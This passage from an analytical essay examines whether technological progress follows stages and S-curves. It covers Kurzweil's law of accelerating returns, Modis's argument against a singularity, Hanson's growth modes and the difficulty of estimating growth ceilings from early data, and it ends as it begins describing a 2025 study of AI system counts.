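This sequence suggests why automation should come last. If people contribute only effort and control, they have nothing left to hand over once machines supply both. But Richta thought people had more to contribute. He expected them to leave the production line and become operators and programmers, and later designers and researchers. *Revolution 4.0 and Coronacrisis as a Civilizational Crossroads?* (Džbánková and Sirůček, 2021) describes his hope that automation would free people from monotonous labour for creative work.

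In Richta's last stage, machines do the production and people do the research, so machines don't outperform humans at everything. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which is better than people at design, would belong to a fourth stage, which Richta doesn't list.

Kurzweil's six epochs are not positions on a curve either. He distinguishes the first four by where information is stored: in atoms and molecules, then in DNA, in brains, and in the designs of hardware and software. An epoch doesn't end when the next begins, since animals with brains still depend on DNA. He stops at six because in the last epoch intelligence spreads through all the matter and energy in the universe and can't spread any further. The end of that epoch would resemble the flat top of an S-curve, but the singularity begins earlier, with the fifth epoch.

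Without such an argument, the last item on a list is only the most recent one. A historian of American transport writing in 1820 might have listed trails, turnpikes and canals, in that order, making canals the final stage.

### When machines overtake people

Machines overtake people when their ability crosses the human level, which can happen anywhere on a curve. Suppose that machine ability follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and a rate of 0.5 a year, and that human ability stays at a fixed level H. (No single number can really measure either, but the simplification does no harm here.) Solving the logistic equation for the time at which machines reach H gives

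t = 2 ln(H/(100 − H))

where t is the number of years after the midpoint, and is negative before it. The table gives the results for five possible human levels.

| Human level | When machines reach it | Speed of machine progress then, in points a year | Machines' ceiling compared with the human level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.2 years before the midpoint | 0.5 | 100 times |
| 30 | 1.7 years before | 10.5 | 3.3 times |
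| 60 | 0.8 years after | 12 | 1.7 times |
| 95 | 5.9 years after | 2.4 | 1.05 times |
| 120 | never | – | 0.83 times |

Every row has the same machines and a different human level. If the human level is 95, machines overtake people late in the curve, pull ahead slowly, and never lead by more than about 5%. If it is 1, they overtake people while progress still looks slow, and nearly all of their growth comes afterwards.

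On a logistic curve, machines can end up more than twice as capable as people only if they overtake them before the midpoint. Anyone who expects machines to leave humanity far behind therefore has to believe that the overtaking comes fairly early on the curve rather than late. Sandberg quotes Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". This is right if the human level is 1 or 30 percent of the curve's ceiling, but if it is 95 percent, machines will always remain about as smart as humans.

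Overtaking doesn't require an S-curve. In what Sandberg calls a "linear takeover", machines improve by the same amount every year, so their growth has no stages for the overtaking to belong to.

Sandberg treats a model by the economist Robin Hanson as the economic version of this. At first AI costs too much to replace anyone, so firms buy ordinary computers, which complement skilled workers and tend to increase the demand for them. As the price of AI falls, firms start using it in place of people, and wages fall along with the price. If computer costs fall at something like the pace of Moore's law, the change from a mostly human economy to a mostly machine one could take only a few years. (Costs on that path fall exponentially, so "linear" is a loose name for this case.)

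In Hanson's model, the economy then grows at least ten times as fast as it does now and doubles within months. He gets this result without assuming that faster economic growth speeds up technological progress, partly because factories can make as many machine workers as employers want, while human workers take years to grow up. Machines could therefore overtake people without technology accelerating first, and the economy could accelerate as a result.

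### What could make the stage final

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". This need not mark a final stage of technology, because it concerns only what people would need to invent. Good expected the machines to go on inventing, and to do it much better than people, so most of the history of technology might still be to come. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, since otherwise people might still need to invent a way to control it.

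Physical limits would eventually stop machines as well as people, but they seem to be a long way off. Sandberg gives the example of stored information, which physics limits to about 10^43 bits in a system with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre. Kurzweil estimates the memory of a human brain at 10^13 bits, so the limit is 10^30 times higher, or about a hundred doublings. If machine memory rose to that limit on a logistic curve with a rate of 0.5 a year, it would pass the human level 138 years before the midpoint. Memory is not the same as intelligence, and other limits may be much tighter. But if physics alone sets the ceiling, machines will probably overtake people near the beginning of the curve.

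If machines outperformed people at everything, human leadership in technology would be over. This has already happened on a small scale in chess, where no human has been able to compete with the best programs since the mid-2000s, and the programs have kept getting stronger. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov came near the end of the contest between people and machines, but computer chess was still far from its final stage. Even the loss of leadership would be final only if people couldn't catch up, and Vinge thought they might improve their own brains.

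### Whether history has stages

Historians have good reasons to distrust a sequence of stages. In the nineteenth century, many scholars believed that all societies pass through the same stages, almost like growing organisms. They took similar tools among distant peoples as a sign that those peoples had reached the same stage. The geographer Friedrich Ratzel, who spent years studying such objects, thought it more likely that the tools had spread from one people to another.

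The history of technology can seem to have a direction because people mostly remember the inventions that succeeded. Grubler points out that a realistic history would consist mostly of failures. In the nineteenth century, American inventors registered more than a thousand patents for devices to stop wood-burning locomotives from throwing out sparks, which set fire to forests and houses. None of the devices solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. Listing the stages as steam, diesel and electricity leaves out these failures and makes the path look more inevitable than it was.

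Richta's stages also had a political direction, since he expected automation to help bring about communism. Džbánková and Sirůček acknowledge that his analysis has been only partly fulfilled, and they give the collapse of the socialist states as one of the main reasons. Automation spread despite that collapse. Sirůček, whose book on Richta Džbánková reviews, considers the work pioneering but concludes that it is fair to call Richta a utopian.

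A defender of stages can reply that a stage can be a conditional forecast, which even Popper allowed, rather than a step on a fixed path. Fisher and Pry's curves fit this description quite well. Peterka derives them from the assumption that an established technology has to pay for its own growth, so a method with lower production costs can displace a more expensive one. His derivation doesn't require history to have a direction, and the forecast changes if the costs do.

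Someone could forecast the end of human leadership in the same way: if machines can do all the work of invention better and more cheaply than people, they will end up doing nearly all of it, unless people prevent them. The wartime effort on synthetic rubber disturbed an otherwise fairly regular substitution, and governments could presumably slow a substitution down as well as speed it up.

A forecast of this kind covers machines replacing human inventors, but not what might later replace those machines. Peterka warns that the substitution model cannot predict the birth of a new technology. To include nuclear power in a forecast of the world's energy supply, Peterka had to add it from outside the model, using an estimate of its costs.

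## How a series of S-curves could produce accelerating growth

An S-curve ends in a plateau, but performance can keep rising if engineers switch to a better method whenever the old one levels off. Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity, by which he means change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, depends on this happening repeatedly. He calls the pattern the law of accelerating returns.

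### The law of accelerating returns

The argument begins with the feedback described earlier, in which better tools help engineers make still better ones. Kurzweil concludes in his 2001 essay that this feedback makes performance rise exponentially. People also spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, which speeds up the improvement, so the growth rate itself increases.

Individual methods of solving a problem, which Kurzweil calls paradigms, still reach their limits, and each follows its own S-curve. His standard example is making computers faster by shrinking the transistors on a chip. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to a critic, he adds that the pressure to find a replacement grows as the current paradigm's limits become apparent. Engineers then switch to a paradigm with a higher limit, and the overall curve continues upwards.

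Kurzweil anticipates the objection that exponential growth always exhausts its resources, as rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He answers that technology draws on the growing power of its own tools and on the variety of ideas and market conditions that inventors can exploit, and that these resources are "relatively unbounded". His answer leaves out money, energy and materials, which inventors also need and which are limited in any given year.

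### Five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil's main evidence is the history of computing. It begins with electromechanical calculators, which the US Census Bureau used in 1890, and continues with machines built from relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Engineers eventually couldn't make vacuum tubes any smaller and still keep the vacuum. Transistors didn't have that limit because they don't need a vacuum.

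He plotted 49 twentieth-century machines by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, but his points curved upwards. The formula he fitted to them rises from 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900 to about 2.5 billion in 2000, while the doubling time falls from 4.1 years to 1.2.

The critic was Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, who asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether such trends were a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and asked whether any calculator from 1901 was better value than a computer from 2001. None was, but that would be true on almost any rising curve, so his reply is much better evidence of growth than of acceleration.

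The dates also count against the idea that new paradigms caused the acceleration. By Kurzweil's figures, computing was improving fastest in 2001, when engineers were still using the integrated circuit, invented around 1958. The fastest growth therefore came within a single paradigm. Relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors had followed one another within a few decades, whereas the integrated circuit is now nearly seventy years old. New paradigms may have kept growth from stopping, but the later acceleration must have come from something else, such as more spending or better design tools.

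### The equations

Kurzweil also wrote the law as equations, which Sandberg restates. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Together the equations give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N(t), the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too:

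dW/dt = c₂N(t)V = c₁c₂N(t)W

The percentage growth rate is now c₁c₂N(t), so it rises in proportion to spending. If knowledge initially grows by 10% a year and spending doubles every decade, knowledge will be growing by 20% a year after ten years and by 40% after twenty.

Kurzweil and Sandberg both give the wrong solution to this equation. In their version, the logarithm of W grows as t², so the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. In the correct solution, the logarithm grows exponentially, as in the formula Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines. Either version could fit the twentieth century fairly well. But if both are set to the same level in 2000 and the same growth rates in 1900 and 2000, their values for 2100 differ by a factor of about 10^15.

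Sandberg objects instead that N comes from outside the model. He asks why spending on computers should grow at a fixed rate when better computers presumably make the economy richer. If N rose in proportion to W, the equation would contain W² and growth would be hyperbolic. In a later discussion, Kurzweil said a power greater than 1 was hard to justify in theory, and he tentatively ruled it out because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

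More fundamentally, the equations contain no S-curves. In them, knowledge always raises computing power in the same proportion, so no method ever reaches a limit and needs a successor. The equations describe how growth would look if successors always arrived in time, but they give no reason to expect this.

### Stacking the curves

Suppose each new method follows an S-curve that multiplies performance by ten. If every S-curve takes twenty years, performance grows exponentially on average, by about 12% a year, with a slowdown near the end of each curve.

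Now suppose the intervals shrink, so that successive S-curves take 20, 20/2, 20/3, 20/4 years and so on. Or suppose the intervals stay at 20 years but each gain is the square root of the one before, so that performance rises by factors of 10, 3.2, 1.8 and 1.3.

| S-curves completed | Year, with equal intervals | Year, with shrinking intervals | Performance, with equal gains | Performance, with shrinking gains |
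| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 100 | 32 |
| 3 | 60 | 37 | 1,000 | 56 |
| 4 | 80 | 42 | 10,000 | 75 |
| 5 | 100 | 46 | 100,000 | 87 |
| 10 | 200 | 59 | 10 billion | 99.6 |

If the intervals shrink while the gains stay equal, growth is faster than exponential and in the long run follows Kurzweil's double exponential. With shrinking gains, performance never passes 100, even if new methods keep arriving on schedule forever. Delays also matter, since average growth in the steady case would fall from 12% to 8% a year if each successor started ten years after the previous method had levelled off.

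An engineer who measured one of these S-curves perfectly would know its ceiling, but not when the next one would begin or how high it would go. New methods can arrive faster and faster while progress slows down. If the intervals between methods and the gains from each both shrink, ten methods are introduced and replaced within 59 years and performance is still below 100. This is a problem for anyone who measures progress by counting paradigm shifts, as Kurzweil does in his chart of evolutionary events.

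How quickly the intervals shrink also matters. *Appendix L: Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, on the historian Michael Bess's website, supposes that progress first doubles in fourteen years and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The fifteenth doubling takes about eight hours, which the appendix treats as an absurd consequence of exponential trends. But the absurdity comes from the repeated halving, which is a feature of hyperbolic growth.

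In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil says the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. If so, people would make twenty years' worth of progress, at the pace of 2000, in the first 12.5 years. The next three blocks of the same size would take 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The time per block roughly halves at first but then shrinks more slowly, and the fifteenth block would still take about eleven months.

### Hyperbolas made of S-curves

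Meyer and Vallée built accelerating growth out of S-curves before Kurzweil did, in *The dynamics of long-term growth* (1975). According to Sandberg, they argued that growth in fields such as power, speed, manufacturing and typesetting had been faster than exponential and was probably hyperbolic. They described each hyperbola as made up of smaller logistic curves for individual technologies.

To produce hyperbolic growth, successive S-curves would have to get shorter very quickly. The quantity C/(T − t) rises tenfold each time nine-tenths of the time remaining before T passes, so each tenfold rise takes a tenth as long as the last. If one tenfold S-curve took twenty years, the next would have to take two years, the third ten weeks, and the fourth a week. Engineers would soon have to replace each method before they had finished building anything with it.

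Meyer and Vallée did not think infinite growth was feasible either. They expected some other pattern to replace the hyperbola, through "soft regulation" or a catastrophe. Their model therefore supports forecasting a turning point, but one at which acceleration ends.

### Cities that have to keep innovating

Cities provide a model in which innovation is needed to avoid disaster. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) compared cities of different sizes in the United States, China and Europe, and found that many quantities are proportional to population raised to some power β. For infrastructure, β is about 0.8, so a city with twice the population needs only about 74% more of it. For wealth and innovation, β is usually above 1. It was 1.27 for new patents in American cities, so a city with twice the population typically had about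 2.4 times as many.

The team, which included the physicist Geoffrey West, then derived an equation for a city's growth:

E dN/dt = Y₀N^β − RN

N is the city's population, and Y₀N^β is the flow of resources available to it. R is the amount of resources needed each year to maintain one person, and E is the amount needed to add another. If β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses all the available resources and the population levels off, as on an S-curve. If β is 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and the city starts large enough to have a surplus, the surplus per person grows with the city, and the population becomes infinite at a finite date.

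In practice a city runs short of resources before then. Bettencourt and colleagues predict that it will stagnate and collapse unless a major innovation changes the conditions and starts a new cycle. The larger the city is at the start of a cycle, the less time it has. By their estimate, a city of one million people has at most about fifty years. If β is 1.2, a city of ten million has about 32 years.

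The city model is less reassuring than Kurzweil's account, although both involve innovation at shorter and shorter intervals. In Kurzweil's account, past success gives people better tools for the next innovation, while in the city model it mainly makes the next innovation more urgent. The equation shows when the next innovation is needed, but it doesn't guarantee that people will innovate in time.

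The evidence for these cycles is fairly thin. Bettencourt and colleagues point to New York, where periods of faster-than-exponential growth became shorter over time, with brief slowdowns between them. But their values of β come mostly from comparing different cities at about the same time, while the growth equation describes one city as it grows. The two differed in Sweden, where *Scaling trajectories of cities* (2019) reports that average wages rose more as a city grew than a comparison between smaller and larger cities would suggest. The study found increasing returns over time, though not reliably in labour markets of fewer than 75,000 people.

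### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson looked for stages in the history of the world economy, using 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Most of these are inferred from population, because direct estimates of output cover only the last century or two.

His preferred fit has three modes of growth. World output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. Each mode is exponential and doesn't level off by itself. Sandberg points out that the growth rate does level off, jumping during a transition and then staying roughly constant.

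Hanson argues that small parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but nearly always slow down once the size of the rest limits them. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so deeply that everything else speeds up too. Farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly, probably because they competed for the same land and labour. The transition from farming to industry was slower because the two helped each other.

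If "singularity" means a phase transition to a new kind of economy, this model includes at least two past singularities and allows for another. Hanson assumed that the next transition would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did, and estimated that the economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain. One way of comparing the modes puts the transition between 2067 and 2120. Another gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode he uses as a guide, and the first two had already passed when he wrote.

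The predicted speed also changed as he revised the work. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the history "weakly suggests" a growth mode with a doubling time of days. That caution seems about right for an extrapolation from so few transitions.

Hanson tested his method by fitting it to data from before 1900 and predicting how much world output would grow in the twentieth century. It grew 37-fold. A simpler version, which adds four exponentials, predicted 35-fold growth, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial transition forty years too late.

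More recent growth also fits the preferred version poorly. In that version, industry and the older modes contribute equally in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year by then, on the way to 11%. The world economy grew by 3% to 4% in most years of the 2010s.

The broad shape of history is less controversial than these numbers. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, by the writer and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, describes the period since the Industrial Revolution as much shorter and much faster-growing than those before it. Karnofsky notes that either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could explain this. If growth accelerates continuously, it should already be speeding up again, but if it moves through separate modes, it could stay at today's rate for centuries until something starts another transition.

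### Does a successor always arrive?

All of these models require a new source of growth to arrive before the old one runs out. Computing has the best record, with four changes of paradigm in about a century. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude method that starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, gives a probability of 5/6 that a fifth change will also succeed, but only 1/2 that the next five all will. These estimates may be too high, because people study computing partly because it has been unusually successful.

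Aviation has a much worse record on speed. An American SR-71 Blackbird still holds the speed record for crewed jets, about 3,500 km/h, set in 1976. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. Steelmakers waited about 35 years for a successor to the open-hearth furnace.

Kurzweil accepts that transport is "resting at the top of an S-curve". He argues that people now meet many of their needs for travel through communication, so there is little pressure for a new paradigm. This may be true of some business meetings, but people evidently still wanted to travel, since airlines carried more than twice as many passengers in 2019 as in 2000. Transport more likely stalled because supersonic flight used too much fuel and made too much noise for the time it saved. Even when there is pressure for a new paradigm, none will take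 over if every candidate's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

He also narrows the law in this reply, writing that it is "specifically the processing and movement of information" that grows exponentially. The 2001 essay applies the law to all technology. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it doesn't support a forecast that technology in general will speed up, unless better information processing can remove bottlenecks in fields such as transport and energy.

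In a 2011 essay, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves raised the general objection that laws like Kurzweil's hold only until they stop holding. Kurzweil replied in *Kurzweil responds: Don't underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that Allen had confused a single paradigm with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes did stop shrinking, but the approaching limit encouraged research on the next paradigm, and computing kept improving.

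Kurzweil is right about vacuum tubes, and many people who predicted the end of progress in computing made this mistake. But Allen's objection also applies to the longer trend, which could stop too. The rebuttal would be stronger if Kurzweil had a rule for what counts as a new paradigm. In 2001 he expected three-dimensional circuits to succeed flat chips, and chipmakers now stack circuits in layers. This could count as the sixth paradigm or as a late form of the fifth. If any continued growth can count as a new paradigm and any stagnation can be explained by a lack of demand, no outcome could show the law to be wrong.

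One general reason to expect successors is that inventors often combine existing technologies, so a larger stock of inventions gives them more to work with. Ten inventions make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) models this process and shows that it can produce a finite-time singularity in the number of inventions. Whether it does depends on how many earlier technologies a new one requires and how quickly old ones go out of date.

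An analysis of long-run growth by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, notes that earlier slowdowns gave way to bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. It also notes that keeping up with Moore's law is getting more expensive, and leaves open whether the pattern will repeat.

### A larger S-curve

Even Kurzweil expects the series to end. He thinks the physical limits on computation will start to matter within a couple of centuries, so his law describes the lower part of a very large S-curve. Modis also thinks the overall curve is logistic, but he puts its ceiling much closer.

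Growth could slow long before physics requires it, because Kurzweil's acceleration depends on spending that grows exponentially. Suppose that computing takes 1% of the world's income and that this share doubles every decade. The share would reach 100% in about 66 years, so its growth would have to slow well before then. In the 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price similarly argued that if the number of scientists grew another hundredfold, there would be two for every man, woman, child and dog.

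Discoveries may also become more expensive. Sandberg cites a law proposed by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher that the total number of first-rate scientific findings is proportional to the logarithm of the total investment. Under this law, each tenfold increase in total investment adds the same number of major findings, so budgets must grow exponentially to produce them at a steady rate. Technology could still improve without such growth, because second-rate findings can be useful and may keep pace with investment.

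Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, give a simple model in which S-curves fit inside a larger one. (This is Perrin Meyer, not the Meyer who worked with Vallée.) They start with logistic growth towards a ceiling, then let new technology raise the ceiling along its own S-curve. Growth can slow, pick up again when the ceiling rises, and then level off for good. The model appears to fit the English and Japanese populations, which each had two pulses of growth.

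Four successful changes of paradigm in computing don't show that new technology will always lift the limit, because the lower half of a larger S-curve would include successes too. Someone watching the second pulse might reasonably make the same mistake. To tell whether computing is on such a curve, we would need to know whether each paradigm adds less than the one before. Nobody can yet measure the total gain from integrated circuits, because engineers are still improving them.

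## Whether growth must level off first, and whether the ceiling can be known

Kurzweil and Modis both expect the growth of computing to level off eventually, but they disagree about how much growth will come first. Kurzweil thinks the ceiling is easily high enough to allow the irreversible transformation he calls the singularity. Modis thinks any trend that already looks explosive must be fairly close to its ceiling.

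### Modis's argument

Modis, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, gives the shortest version of his case. It has four steps:

1. Every exponential trend in real growth is part of a logistic curve.
2. A trend that still looks exponential has reached at most about 13% of its ceiling. Beyond that point the exponential is more than 15% above the logistic, and people would notice the difference.
3. A trend that has begun to look explosive, which Kurzweil calls the knee of the curve, has reached at least 10% of its ceiling, because a smaller one could not affect society very seriously.
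4. A trend at its knee can therefore grow only another seven- to tenfold.

Modis adds that he can't think of any trend today that would be alarming if it had only that much growth left.

He bases the first step on the logistic equation, which he considers a natural law. Exponential growth has to end in a finite world, so a loose version of this step is hard to deny. The exact version, in which growth follows the logistic equation, is less secure, because America's canal network grew logistically and then collapsed, and other kinds of growth might slow down more gradually than a logistic curve does.

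Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a more cautious argument in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They accept that progress is exponential on many measures, but point out that every other technology has followed an S-curve. When growth levels off, a new technology sometimes takes over, but sometimes progress hits a hard limit. They think that less than a century of high technology is too short a record for extrapolating hundreds of years ahead. Their argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of unlimited growth even if nobody knows where the ceiling is, but it doesn't support the idea that the ceiling is near.

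Modis's claim to know roughly where the ceiling is depends on step 3. Step 2 sets a maximum on the share of the ceiling that a trend can have reached, so it shows that at least sevenfold growth remains. Only step 3, which sets a minimum share of 10%, limits the growth still to come. Modis defends that minimum partly as common sense and partly by comparing young trends to tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat while they are less than a tenth of their final height.

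But the effect of a technology on society depends on how much of it there is now, not on how much there will be eventually. Two atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, when the world's arsenal was a tiny fraction of the roughly 70,000 warheads it reached in the 1980s. Computer chips are an even more awkward case. In his longer chapter, Modis allows for at most an eightfold increase in transistors per chip after about 2012, because Gordon Moore expected only three more doublings. That implies a ceiling of roughly 25 billion. Intel's Pentium chip of 1993 had about 3 million transistors, or around a hundredth of 1% of the ceiling, and computers were certainly affecting society by then. (The ceiling also turned out to be too low. Apple's M3 Max chip of 2023 has about 92 billion transistors, although it includes graphics circuits as well as a processor.)

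Finding the knee also requires knowing the ceiling. Modis places the knee for American oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all horses, and calculates that production up to then was 7% of the eventual total. He could do this because he was writing eighty years later. A trend that is still exponential looks the same whether it has reached 10% of its ceiling or a millionth of it. Someone who used the argument in the late 1960s would have concluded that computing could improve only another seven- to tenfold. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil puts the actual improvement since his undergraduate days at several billionfold.

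### Ceilings far above human ability

A ceiling rules out infinite growth, but it may be far above human ability. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, but light is about 25 million times faster than the fastest sprinter, so this limit never prevented vehicles from going faster than people.

Kurzweil's main reply to Modis is of this kind. He says he made the same point about S-curves in his own book and never claimed that exponential trends go on forever. He estimates, from the matter and energy needed to process a bit of information, that the price-performance of computing can still improve by a factor of trillions. A trillionfold improvement takes about forty doublings, compared with a little over three for a tenfold improvement.

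This estimate doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns only the number of calculations, and a trillion times as many might make a machine only modestly better at research. Vinge, who also replied to Modis, asked what level of computation and software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would reach it. That is a better question, because a ceiling would prevent superhuman intelligence only if it were below that level.

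Modis expects computing power to level off at least 25 orders of magnitude below the 10^50 calculations per second that Kurzweil mentions, mostly because people won't want more. This still allows up to 10^25 calculations per second, several million times the speed of the fastest supercomputers of the mid-2020s. He isn't worried by such machines because he thinks fast calculation is only one part of intelligence. That may be true, but it is an objection to Kurzweil's idea of intelligence and doesn't depend on growth following an S-curve.

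### What might set the ceiling

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), lists six kinds of ceiling that AI might reach:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some things, could lose an unfair game, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- **Resources.** The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
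- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far below what some other kind of program could do with the same computing power.
- **Training data.** The available data may lack important information, especially knowledge that people find hard to put into words.
- **Earlier stalls.** Progress may stop sooner because of some limitation in the AI that began the process.

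The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so unless brains do something that no machine can, neither the nature of intelligence nor a shortage of energy can keep machines below human level. Both ceilings are probably much higher than that, because evolution had to make brains small enough to fit through a birth canal.

The other four could be below human level. Limits on hardware and algorithms apply to particular paradigms, so Kurzweil would expect engineers to replace a paradigm that reached its limit. Better algorithms can also make up for slow progress in hardware, and vice versa. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil quotes an estimate by the mathematician Martin Grötschel that the time computers took to solve a production-planning problem fell from 82 years in 1988 to about a minute in 2003, a factor of 43 million. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms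 about 43,000.

Training data may be the most serious of these limits for current AI. Chess programs got past this limit by playing against themselves, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Programmers can often check software automatically too. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on training with answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. An AI could then be far better than people at mathematics but worse at deciding which research is worth doing.

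Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might stop well short of the limit of intelligence, though discussions of the idea sometimes assume it would continue to that limit. A machine that had reached the limit of its training data would not be omniscient or perfectly rational, and two intelligence explosions might end at different levels.

Ord's list leaves out demand, which Modis emphasises. People no longer want much faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. Modis also thinks society restrains trends that grow too fast, often without anyone planning it. His example is nuclear power, which grew unusually quickly in the 1970s until opposition slowed it. A ceiling of this kind is harder to predict than a physical one, because people can change their minds.

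### What early data can show

Forecasters usually try to find a ceiling by fitting an S-curve to the growth so far. Let X be a quantity that grows logistically, with ceiling K, early growth rate r and midpoint at time m:

X = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the bracket is negligible beside the other term, so X is almost the same as the exponential

E = Ke^(r(t − m))

Dividing E by X gives 1 + e^(r(t − m)). If p = X/K is the share of the ceiling reached so far, then e^(r(t − m)) equals p/(1 − p), and therefore

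E/X = 1/(1 − p)

This ratio shows how far the early exponential overstates the true level.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth still possible | Exponential too high by | Early doubling times left before the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 1% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 11% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 4-fold | 33% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 100% | 0 |

Suppose that one technology can still grow a hundredfold and another a millionfold, and that so far they have grown at the same rate. An exponential curve extrapolated from their early growth is now 1% too high for the first and 0.0001% too high for the second. Unless engineers can measure performance to within 1%, they cannot tell the two apart. The warning also comes late, because a quantity that initially doubles every four months goes from 10% of its ceiling to half in about thirteen months.

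The problem is worse in practice because forecasters don't know the early growth rate and have to estimate it from the same data. A slightly lower estimate can hide much of the gap. Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic did. By 1951 the total had reached about 20% of his ceiling, where the formula gives a gap of 25%.

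In 1994 Modis and Debecker used simulations to study how accurately a growth curve's ceiling can be estimated from early data. In this kind of study, researchers generate data from a curve whose ceiling they know, add random errors, fit a new curve and see how far off its ceiling is. Modis cites an error of up to 75% in either direction, at 90% confidence, for data that reach 23% of the ceiling. If the estimated ceiling is 100 and the present level is 23, the true ceiling could be anywhere from 25 to 175. Growth might be almost over, or the level might still rise more than sevenfold.

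Modis applies this figure to world population. He fits an S-curve to the past two thousand years and gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, around the year 2700. He says population has reached 23% of this ceiling, but the six billion alive in 2000 were only about a third of 1% of it. The simulated error for 23% therefore can't apply, and the real uncertainty must be much larger. When he fits the same kind of curve to the years from 1900 to 2009, population levels off this century at no more than about ten billion.

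### How such forecasts have done

Simulations also assume that the true curve is logistic, with a fixed ceiling. Some well-known forecasts failed because the ceiling moved. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to American censuses from 1790 to 1910 and estimated a ceiling of about 197 million people. Their data ran almost to the midpoint of the curve, by which point the ceiling should be fairly easy to estimate. The population passed 197 million in the 1960s and is now above 340 million.

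American oil production followed its S-curve closely for more than a century. The curve implied that yearly output would keep falling after the midpoint around 1970, but drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and output more than doubled between 2008 and 2024.

Modis also expected the number of internet users to level off at 72% of Americans, and at 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union. He thought a new S-curve might follow, but only after about a decade of slow growth. Instead, the number of users worldwide roughly tripled between 2005 and 2015, and more than nine in ten Americans are now online.

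He had more success with AIDS. An S-curve that he fitted to data up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3% of all American deaths, and it matched the figures for the following years well until better treatment brought deaths down. AIDS already caused roughly 1% of American deaths in 1988, so the curve was most of the way to its midpoint. Logistic forecasts can work when growth has gone that far and the ceiling doesn't change.

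Modis also estimates how close a technology is to its ceiling from the time between successive products. He holds that the small S-curves making up a larger one last longest near the larger curve's midpoint and get shorter towards its end. In his example, a worker loading computers onto lorries notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to, and could infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil draws nearly the opposite conclusion, treating shrinking intervals as a sign of acceleration.

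Modis applied the method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted the longest before its successor appeared, and later versions were lasting about half as long, so he estimated that Windows would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012. But Microsoft then waited more than six years to replace Windows 10, longer than it had waited to replace XP.

### Counting AI systems and papers

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied S-curves to the history of AI. They define the singularity as the point at which AI comprehensively surpasses humans and sets off an intelligence explosion. Their main data are yearly counts of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They fitted a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm for AI, and chose the height, midpoint and speed of each curve to minimize the squared error.

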